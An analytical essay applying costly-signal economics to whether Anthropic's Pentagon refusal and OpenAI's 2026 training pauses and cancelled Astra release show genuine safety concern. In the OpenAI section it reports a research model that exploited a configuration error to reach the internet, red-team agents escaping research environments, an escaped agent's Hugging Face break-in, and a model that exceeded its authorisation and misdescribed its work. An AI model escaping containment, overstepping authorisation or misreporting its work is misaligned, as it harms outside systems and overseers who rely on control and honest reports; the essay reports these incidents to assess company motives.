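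The Takshashila Institution's essay uses the term "misguided idealism" for well-meant actions that do harm. Its example is a developer that believes in openness and publishes a powerful model without enough safeguards, which criminals then use for scams or cyberattacks. A fine might stop a company that published the model for money. It is less likely to stop one that believes it is doing good, because a motive that withstands changes in incentives will also withstand incentives that would correct the company's mistake.

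An executive who has deceived herself about her motives will describe them sincerely, so her description is weak evidence of what they are. Mill thought that, in the long run, "the best proof of a good character is good actions".

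## What firms' costly decisions reveal about their motives

Mill's advice to judge character by actions works better for some actions than for others. A safety decision is good evidence that a company cares about others only if a company that cared about profit alone would probably have decided differently. For example, a developer that repairs a fault its customers complain about would do so whether or not it cared about strangers, so the repair is almost no evidence of its motive.

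### How a costly signal works

Economists use the term "costly signal" for a costly decision that reveals something about whoever makes it. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers look at degrees. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find a degree easier to earn, so it may be worth the effort only for them.

Both firms from the previous section bear 25% of the harm they cause, and one also counts another 24% out of concern. A precaution that prevents $100m of expected harm is therefore worth $25m to the profit-seeking firm and $49m to the other. If the precaution costs $10m, both firms take it, and if it costs $60m, neither does. Their decisions differ only when the cost is between $25m and $49m.

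Outsiders rarely know these figures and have to guess how each kind of firm would behave. Suppose an observer thinks a firm is as likely to care about strangers as not, and then learns what it did:

| Act | Chance that a caring firm does it | Chance that a profit-seeking firm does it | Belief that the firm cares, if it acts | Belief that the firm cares, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a fault that customers complain about | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
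| Publishes a safety promise | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Gives up a large contract to protect strangers | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why companies deserve little credit for promises that are easy to make. An observer learns more when a company refuses to make such a promise than when it makes one.

A sacrifice can also bring rewards. If customers and recruits admire it enough, a profit-seeking firm will make the same sacrifice. To judge a firm's motives, an observer therefore has to ask what the firm expected to gain and lose when it decided, which may be very different from what happened later.

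### A challenge to the developers

In early 2026, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, asked whether any leading developer had made a meaningful sacrifice for safety in the previous four years. He excluded acts that predictably improved the company's reputation, funding or products.

Ruthenis thought many people at these companies, perhaps including the leaders, sincerely believed they were acting responsibly. But he expected a company to bend or drop any safety effort that seriously threatened its power or progress. One of his examples was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superhuman AI and never received all the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

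His test is a fair way to judge a company's motives but a poor way to judge how much good it does. Giving safety researchers 5% of a company's computers slows the product teams only slightly, while a safety review that delays a release can cost a lot of sales. A company could therefore fund a lot of useful research without ever making the kind of sacrifice he asked for.

Ruthenis could think of only one recent event that might count, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was then under way.

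### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026), Amodei wrote that using AI to defend democracies was of "existential importance". Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and it held a $200m contract with the Pentagon.

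Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to the German broadcaster DW.

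On 27 February, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred its contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

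The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions, as the National Law Review and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explain:

| | California district court, August 2026 | Washington appeals court, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover what Anthropic did? | No, because it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Yes, because training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as "manipulating" it |
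| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes, which violated its right to free speech | No, the government acted because of the contract dispute |
| Decision | For Anthropic | For the government, by two votes to one |

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic need not have had a bad motive, and held that the law at issue concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason.

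On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

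### What the refusal cost

The expected cost was large. In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone. If other customers were scared away, the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion. But Rao was trying to convince a judge that the damage was serious, so he had a reason to give high figures.

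By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). But the public seems to have liked the refusal, or at least the publicity. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, according to an article on LightSource.

Anthropic's sales were $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion from July to September alone. At that rate, it took in the value of its Pentagon contract in little more than a day. Growth slowed in the summer, but Mowshowitz mainly blamed unpopular models, a data retention problem and strong competition from OpenAI.

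Fast growth can still hide lost customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the lawsuits ended. The company also warned that customers might delay or cancel purchases.

### Whether profit could explain it

When Amodei refused on 26 February, the Pentagon had already threatened to label Anthropic a security risk. A company interested only in money would probably have signed, because it would have kept the contract and apparently given up little. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions it would have had to drop had not affected a single government mission.

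Anthropic might still have had reasons to refuse. Some valuable researchers could have resigned, and the government might have answered one concession with further demands. A reputation for principle could also have attracted customers. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on those customers being worth more than what it would lose in a fight with the president, especially when it was about to seek a stock market listing. It filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June.

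Ruthenis had said in advance that his opinion of Anthropic would improve if, for example, it lost the partnership "at great cost" and survived as a frontier developer. Anthropic lost the partnership and survived, but it is debatable whether the cost was great, since its revenue for nine months was about seven times that of the whole previous year. He also thought it might quietly give way later, which could still happen.

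The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will risk a lot of money to prevent certain uses of its models. It is weaker evidence about other dangers, because a company that will not compromise on surveillance may still speed up development under competitive pressure. In the same month, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

### OpenAI stops and starts

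OpenAI mostly sacrificed time. According to *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026), the company stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in August 2026 after finding security risks in its forthcoming model, Astra. It paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet.

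During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

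By then OpenAI had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what it was authorised to do, or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

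Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the delay cost. If the cancelled model would have raised sales by 5%, a six-week delay cost nearly $300 million at the company's annualized revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI may also have lost ground to Anthropic, which Mowshowitz thought clearly had the best model available during the delay. OpenAI's revenue was flat that autumn, and the missing release may partly explain this.

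Even so, a company that cared only about profit might well have done the same. OpenAI's business customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its authority and then misdescribes what it did. OpenAI was also under investigation for the Hugging Face break-in and raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the delay reduced the chance of an accident that would cut this valuation by 5% by just one percentage point, that alone would be worth $625m, about twice the estimated loss of sales.

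The training pauses are slightly better evidence of concern, because customers don't see how a developer trains its models and would not have demanded a pause. But the pauses were short, and they also served OpenAI's interests, since another escaped agent could have broken into another company or into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also cite the pauses publicly, as a spokesperson did when the Associated Press asked about the company's motives for warning of danger.

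OpenAI's behaviour earlier in the year makes profit a more plausible explanation. Before the break-in, its executives had reportedly put speed ahead of better monitoring. Afterwards, much the same executives were willing to wait. The break-in had made carelessness more expensive, which would be enough to persuade someone who cared only about money. But it had also shown that the danger was real, so the same change would be expected from executives who cared about the public and had underestimated the risk.

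### What critics see in the warnings

Executives have also warned that their products could be catastrophic. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Such warnings usually cost a company much less than losing a contract or delaying a model, and critics think the companies benefit from them.

Some suspect that the companies want rules that favour them. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argued that the leading developers have few lasting advantages over their competitors and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that the companies called for slower development just as cheaper Chinese models were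 undercutting them. A Mozilla report had put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months.

Both critics think the fears are at least partly sincere. Von Thun called many of the companies' views on safety "very genuinely held", and Loke saw a mixture of real concern and commercial anxiety.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from existing dangers, such as military AI systems already used to kill people. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thought the companies wanted to look like safe investments before going public.

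### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered that these stories are clearly false, and gave three reasons.

Alexander argued that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also pointed to people who had risked or given up money when they left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2m in shares, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

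This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but much weaker evidence about why they talk about it. A company can profit from warning people about a real danger, as a lock maker does when it warns them about burglars. Kokotajlo believes that AI will probably kill everyone, yet he told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was dissipating the political will to do something about the danger.

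Alexander's historical argument is more informative about motive. Amodei was already debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped AI developers could be persuaded to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of developers that might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how to raise more money and win.

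Amodei's fear therefore cannot have come from his interest in Anthropic's shares. He also wanted cooperation years before the Chinese competition that made Loke suspicious. But someone can hold an old belief sincerely and still propose the version of it that suits his company. We also cannot infer much from Amodei's record about the other executives who endorsed his call for a slowdown.

Alexander also argued that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and this argument has some merit. President Trump called the talk of danger a "hoax", his administration rejected the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, and customers sued the companies over the proposed slowdown. Public warnings could also help a future victim prove that a developer knew its product was dangerous.

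However, even if the warnings hurt a firm commercially, it may still have issued them for commercial gain. The warnings have also done less commercial damage than this argument requires. After Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", they paid more for its shares than it had first asked. That warning is poor evidence of sincerity, because companies preparing to sell shares commonly disclose a long list of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

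Shoker's complaint does not fit Anthropic very well, since the company lost its Pentagon contract over weapons and surveillance. The suspicion about favourable rules is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the details of what the companies propose. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to choose their own evaluators, not asking for more oversight from that agency. Amodei had called for mandatory testing in June, so this criticism applies better to the September proposals than to Anthropic's whole record. If a developer supported a rule that cost it more than its rivals, that would be much stronger evidence of its motives.

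### The limits of the inference

A costly decision shows roughly the minimum a company is willing to sacrifice for a goal. Anthropic's refusal suggests that it would risk at least hundreds of millions of dollars to keep its models from certain uses. Its prospectus also suggests an upper limit on what it will sacrifice. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own initiative but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

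Anthropic argues that if it fell behind, less careful developers would set the pace. Ruthenis would answer that a company seeking power would tell itself the same thing. Both explanations predict that Anthropic will keep up with its rivals, so the fact that it does cannot show which is right. The evidence suggests that Anthropic's concern for safety is real but limited. OpenAI's pauses and cancelled model provide almost no evidence about its motives.

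Outsiders also hear mostly about the sacrifices companies choose to publicise, which are the ones most likely to bring them credit. A manager who quietly delays a model because of a danger nobody else would have found gives better evidence of concern, but the public never learns about it. The independent evaluators Amodei wants inside the companies might see such decisions, and also decisions to release a model despite such a danger.
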